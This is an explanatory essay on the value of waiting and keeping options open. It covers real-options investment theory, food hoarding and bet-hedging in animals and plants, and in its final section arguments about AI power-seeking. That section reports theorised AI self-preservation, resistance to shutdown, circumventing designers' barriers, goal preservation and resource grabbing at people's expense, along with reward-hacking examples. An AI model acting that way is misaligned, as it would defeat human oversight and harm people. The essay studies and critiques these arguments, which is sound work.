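As before, r is the riskless interest rate, and σ is now the volatility of the project's value. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from a finished project as a fraction of its value. It corresponds to a share's dividend, and the firm forgoes this income while it waits to invest.

Pindyck derives the formula for β by considering a firm that holds the option and sells short just enough of the project, or of an asset that moves with it, to cancel the risk. The combined position must earn the riskless rate, so β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

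With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, (r − δ)/σ² is zero and 2r/σ² is 2, so β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. A project that costs 100 should therefore wait until it is worth 200. McDonald and Siegel state this as a rule of thumb: if investors are neutral towards risk, the project's expected growth is zero and the variance σ² equals the interest rate, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Other values of σ and δ give other thresholds:

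| Volatility σ | Payout rate δ | β | Threshold for a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 142 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 200 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 276 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 139 |

Higher volatility makes the opportunity more valuable and also raises the threshold. Zhao points out in *Real Options and Environmental Economics* that higher volatility does not always make investment less likely, because a more volatile project also has a better chance of reaching a high threshold. According to McDonald and Siegel, if investors are risk-averse and the project tends to do well when the stock market does, higher volatility can make the opportunity less valuable by raising the return that investors demand.

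A higher payout rate δ lowers the threshold because waiting costs more. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became. For the same reason, the holder of an American call on a share that pays no dividends never gains by exercising it early.

The effect of the interest rate on the threshold depends on what else stays fixed. Pindyck holds δ fixed. If r rises from 4% to 8% while δ stays at 4%, the threshold rises from 200 to 278, because postponing the cost saves more interest. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so δ rises along with r and the threshold falls to 164.

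McDonald and Siegel pointed out that their formula for the timing of a firm's investment was the same one Paul Samuelson and Henry McKean had already obtained for a share option that never expires.

### Opening, closing and abandoning

Firms can often change course after they invest. In 1985 Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz used option pricing to value a mine whose owner can open it, close it for a time or abandon it as the price of the metal changes. More generally, Pindyck describes the owner of a finished plant as having an option, at every future date, to pay the cost c of making a unit and receive its price P. The plant is worth the total value of these options. A forecast that assumes production at every price undervalues the plant because it includes losses that the owner can avoid by stopping production.

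If a project is costly to start and stop, the price that justifies starting it is higher than the price that justifies stopping it. The owner of an idle mine waits for a price well above the running cost before opening it, because the price may fall again. The owner of a working mine accepts some losses before closing it, because the price may recover. At prices in between, owners leave their mines as they are, so one of two identical mines can be open while the other is shut. Economists call this *hysteresis*, an effect that outlasts its cause. Pindyck's example is foreign firms that entered the American market when the dollar was strong and kept selling there after it weakened.

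### Why only bad news matters

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983), Bernanke found that the decision to wait depends on possible bad outcomes and not on possible good ones, which economists call the bad-news principle. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

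The widget factory shows why. If the price rises, a firm that waited misses $100 of first-year income but saves about $73 by paying the $800 a year later, so it is $27 worse off than if it had built at once. If the price falls, a firm that built at once has spent $800 on income worth $600, and waiting would have avoided that $200 loss. With even odds, waiting gains ½ × 200 − ½ × 27, or about $86 on average. This calculation does not use the good price of $150, so if that price were $300, both plans would be worth $750 more and waiting would still be better by $86. But if the bad price were $70 instead of $50, building at once would no longer risk a loss, and the firm should build.

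Volatility still raises the value of the opportunity through its good outcomes, as it does for a share option. Those outcomes do not affect when the firm should invest, because it collects them whether it invests now or later. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extends the result to profits that keep moving up and down, and concludes that a tax or price ceiling affecting only profits above the investment threshold makes a project less valuable but does not change the threshold. In the widget case, a ceiling of $120 would reduce the value of either plan by $150.

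Bernanke wanted to explain why investment swings so much over the business cycle. In his main example, oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms in an importing country can buy energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. Either kind may look better than holding cash, yet firms may buy neither until they know which they will need. A single surprise can therefore cause a slump in investment, then a boom once its consequences are clear.

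### Rivals and assets without a market

The examples so far assume the firm can wait without losing its opportunity. Pindyck mentions a market with room for only one firm, where a firm that waits may lose everything to a competitor. McDonald and Siegel solved a similar case, where the opportunity can become worthless at any moment, for example because another inventor brings out a cheaper product. If this happens with probability λ per year, the firm discounts the future at r + λ instead of r, with the project's expected growth unchanged. In the example with a threshold of 200, the threshold falls to 146 if λ is 10% and to 121 if λ is 50%. As λ increases, the rule approaches the ordinary one of investing as soon as the project is worth more than it costs.

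Not all competition has this effect. Maoz and Zhao both report John Leahy's 1993 result that, in an industry any number of identical firms can enter, each firm should enter at the same product price as it would if it ignored the others. New entrants limit how high the price can rise, which lowers the value of investing now and of investing later. The entry price stays the same because competition removes only good news, which, under the bad-news principle, does not affect when to invest. Zhao notes that when a few rivals watch one another, the value of staying flexible may rise or fall depending on how they interact.

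This method is also limited by the need for a traded asset, or a changing mixture of assets, that moves exactly as the project's value does, just as pricing a share option requires the share. Pindyck thinks it is reasonable to assume one exists for most commodities, such as oil or copper, but perhaps not for a new product unlike any existing one. Without one, the firm can still compare plans by working backwards from the outcomes, as in a decision tree, but it must choose its own discount rate. No theory gives the right rate without assumptions about the tastes of investors or managers. A firm that expects no growth in the project's value and discounts at 4% gets the threshold of 200, while one that discounts at 8% gets 164. The option's value then depends on tastes, although both firms still find that waiting has value.

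### Whether firms follow the rule

Many managers do not calculate option values. For *The theory and practice of corporate finance* (2001), John Graham and Campbell Harvey surveyed 392 chief financial officers. About three-quarters said they always or almost always used net present value, and about a quarter said the same of real options.

Managers might still come close to the best timing with a rule of thumb. In the table of thresholds, the opportunity is worth 25 under the best rule, but a firm that invests at 150 or waits until 300 gets 22.2, or 89% of the maximum. A manager who requires every project to be worth one and a half times its cost would therefore do nearly as well as one who solved for β, though one who invests as soon as a project is worth its cost would gain nothing.

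In the mid-1980s the price of oil fell while uncertainty about future prices rose. Pindyck observes that oil companies then paid more than ever for offshore leases, although they spent less on developing oilfields and produced less. This is some evidence for the theory, which predicts such behaviour when volatility rises, because a lease is an option to drill. But it is only one episode, and the fall in price would have discouraged drilling anyway.

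Statistical tests were slow to follow, and Zhao's survey names only two, from 1988 and 1993. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014), Ryan Kellogg ran a closer test on oil drilling in Texas. He used the prices of options on oil futures to measure how much volatility traders expected in the price of oil. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, and the size of their response was consistent with the theory.

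It is harder to tell whether the same thing happens across a whole economy. Gilchrist, Sim and Zakrajsek describe irreversible investment as the traditional explanation of how changes in uncertainty affect economic activity. But firms may also invest less in uncertain times because lenders charge them more, and a fall in total investment could have either cause. Kellogg's result is stronger evidence because he compared the size of the response with the theory's prediction for a single kind of irreversible investment.

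## Food storing in evolutionary biology

Many animals hoard food, storing it to eat later. Scatter-hoarders, such as willow tits, which are small northern songbirds, spread their food over many hiding places, called caches, while larder-hoarders, such as hamsters, keep it in one or a few. Vinken (2024), in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae*, reports estimates that birds of the tit family hide 45,000 to 150,000 items a year and eat most of them in winter. Scandinavian winters often bring temperatures of −25°C and only five or six hours of daylight. Up to half the tits in a northern population may die, mainly from lack of food.

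A tit can prepare for winter without knowing that winter is coming. Suppose some tits inherit a slightly stronger tendency to hide food. If they survive the winter more often, they leave more young, and the tendency becomes more common. Over many generations, natural selection can produce, without any reasoning, a habit that looks like planning. The triggers can be simple. For example, tits hoard more when researchers keep them on short days than on long ones. Vinken also simulated birds that hid food only when they had a surplus and otherwise responded to their own fat reserves. These rules were enough to reproduce the short-term hoarding and retrieval that ornithologists see in winter.

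Biologists use game theory and dynamic programming, borrowed from mathematics and economics, to work out which hoarding habits selection should favour. Their central concept is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. In *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021) modelled mice that eat seeds up to a certain limit in autumn and cache the rest. They searched for the limit at which a few mice with a slightly higher or lower one would not leave more descendants than the others. The habit itself evolves through a similar search, which happens through births and deaths without any calculation.

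### The problem of theft

Hoarding is hard to explain because other animals can steal the food. In 1978 Malte Andersson and John Krebs published a model of when hoarding can evolve in a group where only some birds hoard.

Suppose five birds live in the same wood. A bird that hoards in autumn hides food worth 10 but loses 3 through the energy it uses and its exposure to predators. The food would otherwise be gone by winter, and the five birds together find all the hidden food. The table compares equal sharing with a case in which each owner recovers 60% of its store and the other four birds take 10% each.

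| Birds that hoard | Equal shares: hoarder | Equal shares: non-hoarder | Owner finds 60%: hoarder | Owner finds 60%: non-hoarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | – | 7 | – |

If all five birds hoard and each eats an equal share of the stored food, each gets 7. A bird that stops hoarding gets 8, because it eats the same share of the others' food without the effort of storing any. Hoarding then declines until every bird gets nothing. If each hoarder instead finds 60% of its own food, a bird that stops hoarding drops from 7 to 4. A lone hoarder also does better than its neighbours, so hoarding can spread when it is rare.

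More generally, let H be the value of a store, c its cost, a the fraction that the owner recovers and b the fraction that each other bird takes. In a group with m hoarders, a hoarder gets aH + (m − 1)bH − c and a non-hoarder gets mbH. The hoarder does better if

(a − b)H > c.

When the shares are equal, a and b are the same, so any cost of hoarding leaves hoarders worse off than non-hoarders. In the example, an owner has to recover more than 44% of its store, slightly over three times as much as each of the others. Andersson and Krebs also required that hoarding the food be better than leaving it in place.

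Some real owners have an advantage of this size. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The effect of dominance on food hoarding*, cite studies that traced radioactively labelled food in birds' feathers and found that willow tits and Siberian jays recovered five to seven times as much of their own caches as thieves did. In most studies of rodents, according to Zwolak and colleagues, owners were only two to four times as likely as other animals to find a cache. Memory is one source of the advantage, but Vinken notes that tits do not reliably remember a cache for more than about 30 days. For food hidden in October and eaten in January, a private feeding area or a personal preference for certain kinds of hiding place may matter more.

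### Hoarding without a recovery advantage

*The history of scatter hoarding studies* (2010) credits the 1978 paper with establishing that hoarding cannot evolve unless hoarders are more likely than other animals to recover the food they store. Smulders had already found an exception in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding* (1998). In his model, hoarders with no special ability to find their own stored food can invade a population of non-hoarders if winters are very severe.

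The two results differ because Smulders compared a hoarder with the whole population, not only with its own group. Suppose a severe winter doubles the value of a store to 20, while the cost stays at 3 and the five birds share equally. A lone hoarder gets 4 − 3 = 1, and its four neighbours get 4 each. The hoarder does worst in its own group, but better than birds in groups where nobody hoards, which get nothing. If nearly all groups have no hoarders, the lone hoarder does better than the population average and hoarding spreads.

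In this example, a hoarder gains whenever its equal share of its own store is worth more than what it loses by storing the food, which is more likely in a small group. Smulders likewise found that small groups and separate feeding areas keep non-hoarders from benefiting once hoarding is established. Brodin and colleagues describe a stable mixture of hoarders and thieves when hoarders are no better than others at recovering the food they stored, though they doubt that real hoarders lack this advantage.

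Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, found that animals often lose between 2% and 30% of their caches to thieves per day. At 2% a day, thieves would take half of an untouched store in about five weeks, and at 30%, in two days. Vander Wall and Jenkins argued that many small animals can tolerate this because the thieves hoard too, and their caches can be robbed in return. In the example where owners recover 60%, each of five hoarders loses 4 to the others and takes 4 from them. They also argued that such a system can resist cheats that steal without hoarding. The system in the example does so because a bird that stopped hoarding would keep the 3 it uses up by hoarding but lose the 6 it recovers from its own store.

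Birds can tolerate theft without sharing willingly. *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) reports that chickadees, which are North American tits, used all available hiding places equally when no other bird was watching. When a familiar group member could see them, they switched to places facing away from it, out of its sight.

Spreading food out also protects against losing everything at once. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave dyed food to nine kangaroo rats and looked for the dye in animals' droppings. Other animals had stolen from five of the nine, but even these owners ate at least as much of their caches as any single thief did. A larder is safer if its owner can defend it. For *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, Donald and Boutin (2011) marked spruce cones in the stores of territorial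 squirrels in Yukon, Canada. Only 14% of the squirrels stole, and they took 0.3% of the stored cones.

### Rank and the size of a store

In many winter flocks, high-ranking birds can steal from low-ranking ones but not the reverse. Brodin and colleagues modelled one dominant and one subordinate bird, each with its own part of the trees. The dominant can feed in both parts, but the subordinate can feed only in its own. A bird's chance of survival is proportional to the food it eats times e^(−kh), where h is the number of items it stores and k measures how strongly storing reduces survival.

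Let h₀ be the number of items in each part in winter without any hoarding. If owners have no recovery advantage, the dominant takes the same proportion of the subordinate's food however much there is. The subordinate therefore does best with the h that maximises

e^(−kh) × (h₀ + h).

Setting the derivative equal to zero gives h = 1/k − h₀. Brodin and colleagues set k at 0.000025 and h₀ at 10,000, so the best store is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000 items. If the trees held 40,000 items anyway, the subordinate should store nothing. Theft does not change the best store because it reduces the return from every store size by the same proportion.

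Under these assumptions, the dominant should store nothing and rob the subordinate. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals don't store food, and inferred that owners must be better than thieves at recovering their own stores. When they let the subordinate find four times as much of its own food as the thief did, the best number of items to store was 22,943 for the dominant and 31,615 for the subordinate. Even with this advantage for the owner, the dominant should store nothing if winter food exceeds about 18,250 items.

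The totals depend heavily on k, which is hard to measure. With the assumed value, storing 30,000 items would by itself reduce a bird's chance of survival to 47%, and mortality that high occurs only in severe winters. Brodin and colleagues consider the ratio between the two birds' stores more reliable than the totals.

In *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, Brodin and Lundborg (2003) tested the model in a field experiment. As predicted, subordinates stored food faster than dominants, and hoarding increased as conditions got worse, with a larger relative increase among dominants. In earlier observations of willow tits by Kimmo Lahti and colleagues, subordinates stored more while foraging naturally, but dominants stored more at feeders available only for a short time.

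### Irregular seed crops

Many trees produce very large seed crops in some years and few seeds in others, a pattern biologists call masting. Zwolak and colleagues modelled its effect on hoarding, using figures mostly from European beech trees and yellow-necked mice. Many mice starve between large crops, so when the next large crop arrives, few mice are left to steal stored seeds and each survivor has plenty.

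When food is plentiful, an animal also gives up less reproduction by saving some, because each extra seed eaten at once adds fewer young. Suppose a mouse raises 6x/(300 + x) young by eating x seeds, has a 36% chance of surviving until winter, and then recovers half of what it cached.

| Seeds gathered | Seeds cached | Young lost in autumn | Young expected from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 1 | 0.43 |
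| 900 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Caching this much is a mistake in the poor year but worthwhile in the good one. Zwolak and colleagues assumed the 36% survival rate for each four-month period. In their model, better survival in autumn favours more caching because a mouse is more likely to live to use the food it stored. Better survival in winter or summer favours less caching because more mice then compete for the next large crop and steal from caches.

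Zwolak and colleagues concluded that when seed crops vary greatly from year to year, caching can evolve even if animals are little better than others at finding the food they stored. Their model predicts that plants that rely on scatter-hoarders to disperse their seeds should have more irregular crops than other plants. Their crops are more irregular than those of plants that rely on fruit-eating animals, but this supports the model only weakly, because irregular crops also help trees by yielding more seeds in a good year than animals can eat.

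### Body fat as a reserve

Small birds also store energy as fat, which they build up by day and burn at night. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, treated the amount of fat as a balance between two ways of dying. A fatter bird can survive longer without food, but it has to spend more time feeding in view of predators and is probably slower to escape them. The best amount of fat is the one that minimises the total risk of death. In this example, each extra unit of fat halves the risk of starvation and adds three percentage points to the risk from predators:

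| Units of fat | Risk of starving | Risk from predators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1% | 17% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 1% | 13% | 14% |

The bird does best with 2 units. The best number would rise to 3 if a harsher winter doubled every starvation risk, and fall to 1 if predators were twice as dangerous. Lima's simulations likewise predicted that birds should be heavier when food is more often unavailable and lighter when predators are a greater threat.

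Real birds carry less fat than they could. They are heaviest in midwinter, when food is hardest to find, so the food supply alone does not determine their weight. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, linked changes in the body mass of British great tits since 1950 to large changes in the number of sparrowhawks, their main predator. They found that individual birds had adjusted their own mass, which rules out the explanation that hawks simply caught more of the heavy ones. It is less certain how fat increases the danger. Vinken cites experiments in which heavier birds took off more slowly, but also one in which small amounts of fat made no difference to willow tits.

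Caches can replace some of this fat. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, notes that hoarders can be leaner because they store energy outside their bodies. Vinken analysed the weights of wild tits in the United Kingdom and found that both hoarding and non-hoarding species grew heavier in winter, but the increase was smaller in the hoarders.

### Seeds that wait

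Many desert annuals keep part of each year's seed in reserve, dormant in the soil even when conditions are good. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes the model Dan Cohen used to explain this in 1966. In the model, a seed that germinates in a good year produces Y new seeds, one that germinates in a bad year produces none, and a dormant seed survives to the next year with probability V.

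Suppose Y is 8, V is 0.8, and good and bad years are equally likely. The table shows the factor by which the number of seeds changes in each kind of year, for different fractions germinating. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two factors, is the average yearly growth factor over a long run with equal numbers of good and bad years.

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
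|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.8 | × 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1/4 | × 2.6 | × 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 4/9 | × 4.0 | × 0.44 | 2.2 | 1.33 |
| 3/4 | × 6.2 | × 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.11 |
| 1 | × 8.0 | × 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest arithmetic average growth, but its line dies out in the first bad year. If p is the probability of a good year and pY is greater than V, the best fraction of seeds to germinate in the long run is (pY − V)/(Y − V), which is 4/9 here. Biologists call holding back some seeds *bet-hedging*, accepting a lower average in return for less variation. Unlike quasi-option value, the gain does not depend on learning about the coming year. It arises because yearly growth factors multiply, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

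*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging, and cites studies that clearly demonstrated it in Sonoran Desert annuals. However, the geometric mean of fitness may not be the right quantity to maximise. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that a strategy can have the highest geometric mean without having the best chance of long-term survival. A small population may die out in an early run of bad years even if its long-run growth rate is high. This objection could change what fraction of seeds should stay dormant, but a plant with no dormant seeds would still lose all its seeds in the first bad year of Cohen's model.

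### Whether hoarders survive better

The most direct field evidence comes from *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (1995), which found that squirrels that recovered more tree seeds from caches gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. Squirrels that spent more time recovering food also lived longer. Females that did so tended to wean more young over their lives, although they were not significantly more likely to have a litter in spring.

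These are correlations, and squirrels that are healthy or have rich territories might recover more seeds and also live longer. Experiments can separate the effect of food from the effect of health. In a field study that Vinken describes, willow tits and crested tits that received extra food were less likely to die in winter. This shows that more winter food improves survival, but not that the benefits of hoarding outweigh its disadvantages.

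Willow tits get an estimated 25% to 85% of their winter diet from stored food, and Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, gets 70% to 100%. Blue tits and great tits belong to the same family as willow tits but do not hoard. Vinken reports evidence that hoarding evolved only once in that family, and that the species that hoard tend to live in northern woods where food is more seasonal.

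Selection therefore favours storing food only if the food will be more valuable later than now and the owner is likely enough to survive and recover it for storing to be worthwhile. Even then, a larger store is not always better. With Brodin and colleagues' figures for a subordinate without a recovery advantage, a store of 50,000 items is about 9% worse for survival than one of 30,000.

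## The argument that most goals lead an AI to seek resources and options

Hoarding evolved in tits because it helped them leave descendants, but an AI system could have almost any goal, and its designers may not know exactly which one it has. Some theorists think they can still predict part of its behaviour, because a few things, such as surviving and having resources, would help it achieve nearly any goal.

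Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took great care to prevent this. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He made the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, which he gave in March 2008 to present the paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

### From a goal to a need for resources

The argument applies to any system, however it was built, that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Such a system can change its own software or hardware. A chess robot that finds a faster algorithm will play better in every later game, so improving itself serves its goal. If the designers block the robot's access to its own code, it can still do better by getting around the barrier, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved program.

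Omohundro next argued that self-improving systems would come to maximise expected utility. He relied on a theorem from economics, according to which any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses that bring it no benefit. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to move and end up where they started. Competitors in markets and in nature tend to remove such weaknesses by exploiting them, but weaknesses that nobody is exploiting can remain. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove those before anyone exploited them, if doing so took few enough resources.

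Some philosophers doubt the argument that the threat of losses will drive agents to maximise expected utility. Tarsney is one of them, although he assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own work. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. But the rest of the argument does not need perfect consistency, because a robot with inconsistent preferences about cities still cannot play chess while it is switched off.

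A system that maximises a utility function has a reason to keep that function unchanged, because a future version with different goals would pursue those instead. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, part of it might take up more storage than it was worth, or an agent might gain by visibly adopting a desire for revenge, which would deter others from harming it. Like the bet in Schelling's house sale, the desire for revenge is a visible commitment that has drawbacks but still benefits the agent.

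Self-protection follows in the same way, because a robot that has been destroyed can't play chess. So does the pursuit of space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a chess robot could benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and that having copies in different places would make the loss of any one copy less serious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot should avoid being turned off, although "very smart people" still argued against the idea.

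The claim that an AI system would seek resources rests on the menu inequality. Omohundro also said that the system would not particularly care whom it hurt in getting those resources. This second claim does not follow from the inequality, and is true only if the system's goal gives little weight to the people it might hurt.

### Two claims in Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom defended the missing assumption with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A very intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island, and its intelligence would not make it care about people.

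Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because an agent can have an instrumental reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it. Most people, for example, file a tax return to avoid trouble, without any drive to do so.

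Bostrom argued that even an agent with a modest goal may have reason to keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no drawback and it has no better use for its time. An agent that cares only about one planet could use materials from elsewhere to build defences around it. Bostrom thought that spacecraft able to copy themselves would make such materials obtainable with very little effort. He also noted that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent without the necessary technology, and that equally powerful rivals may have already taken what an agent could reach.

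In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by stopping to accumulate resources.

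Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that a superintelligent system could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability reduces the time and energy a task takes, whatever the agent wants. But whether the agent minds the side effects, such as harm to people, depends on its goals.

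Thorstad adds that even the claim about pursuit is too weak to support predictions of catastrophe. Those predictions require many agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and most people who want money do not want to rule the world. The usual argument for this stronger claim is that training can give a system the wrong goals. In one experiment he cites, an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

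Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but expects them to shrink as systems learn from broader data. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it has the means. The two experiments are also a poor guide to how a much more capable system would behave, because their agents were very simple.

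### Taking resources from a region the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model's world consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may need some resources to start but uses none of them up and produces more.

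Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a cheap lunch there would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without those resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the human region. This is because using the cheap lunch beats even the best plan that leaves the region alone. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as what happens there matters less to it than the gain elsewhere.

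They illustrate this with a world made of bits. In a small version, the human region and one other region each contain three bits, all set to 0. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the other region. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn one of the other region's bits to change another, and ends with a single 1. Burning the three human bits instead gives it enough energy to change all three bits in the other region to 1s.

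An agent that cares about the human region may still interfere with it. If each 1 there counts twice as much as a 1 elsewhere, the agent will use up the other region's resources and set every bit in the human region to 1, which may not be what the inhabitants want. In this model, people are safe only if the agent's values for their region match theirs, or if the agent would lose more than it gained by interfering.

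Others had argued that intelligent machines would trade with people instead of robbing them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than force would. They thought a much more powerful agent would gain more by force, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They acknowledged that no real system can find the best possible plan, and that survival is awkward to represent in their model because the agent stands outside the world it acts on.

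### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what proportion of goals favour keeping options open. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

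A reward function R assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. At every step, the agent collects the reward of the state it occupies. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. A *policy* specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest total discounted reward. V\*(s) is that highest total for an agent starting in state s.

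Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of what an agent starting there could achieve:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into a typical reward per step.

Suppose an agent is in a final state, which it can never leave. It collects R at every step, so V\* = R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. If rewards are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the power of a final state is therefore the average of R, which is 1/2. If the agent can instead step into either of two final states, it picks the better one, and the power is the average of the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3. With n final states to choose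 from, the power is n/(n + 1). This is the same learning inequality, with uncertainty about the goal instead of uncertainty about the world.

Power defined this way depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every function rewarded only being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds for any initial choice of reward functions.

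### Why the larger set wins more often

Suppose a robot stands at a fork between two corridors. The left corridor leads to room L, and the right corridor leads to a choice between rooms A and B. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there forever, and it is so patient that only the reward of that room matters. If the three rooms have different rewards, the rooms have six possible rankings by reward.

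| Best room | Second | Worst | Optimal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | B | Left |
| L | B | A | Left |
| A | L | B | Right |
| A | B | L | Right |
| B | L | A | Right |
| B | A | L | Right |

Four of the six rankings favour going right. In any such count, at least as many rankings favour right as left, because every ranking that favours left can be turned into one that favours right by exchanging the rewards of L and A. The exchange makes A the best room, and different rankings remain different after it. The rankings with B at the top also favour right, which gives right its majority.

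The count depends only on which room gets which reward, so it is the same whether the three rewards are 9, 5 and 1 or 1, 0.01 and 0. With a thousand rooms on the right and one on the left, going right would be the better choice in 1,000 out of every 1,001 rankings.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this argument for patient agents. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the first set contains a copy of the second with some states' labels swapped. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards across states favour the first action as the second. If the first set also has an extra outcome that would be the best for some reward function, then for some sets of rewards, more rearrangements favour the first action than the second.

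For less patient agents, the copy must also include the steps along the way. It does in the example, because the two corridors can be swapped as well as rooms L and A. But an agent that cares only about its next reward compares just the corridors, and each corridor is better under exactly half the rearrangements.

In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves the player in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient optimal agents would generally avoid shutdown if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

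The optimal action can differ from the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give a case in which the action leading to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. One layout that gives these figures lets the agent either enter a lobby, where it can stay forever or continue to one of two rooms, or take a shortcut straight to either room. The agent has three places to end up if it enters the lobby, compared with two if it takes the shortcut. But an agent that prefers one of the rooms to the lobby loses time by going through the lobby, so only agents that like the lobby best should go there.

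The theorems also assume an optimal agent that can see the state of its environment. Turner and colleagues point out that any reader could follow some policy that picks a winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about. By this measure, an agent that gets better at planning becomes more powerful even if its surroundings stay the same.

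### Whether each goal should count once

Two thirds of the rankings favour going right, but this would imply a two-thirds probability that a real robot will go right only if each ranking were equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

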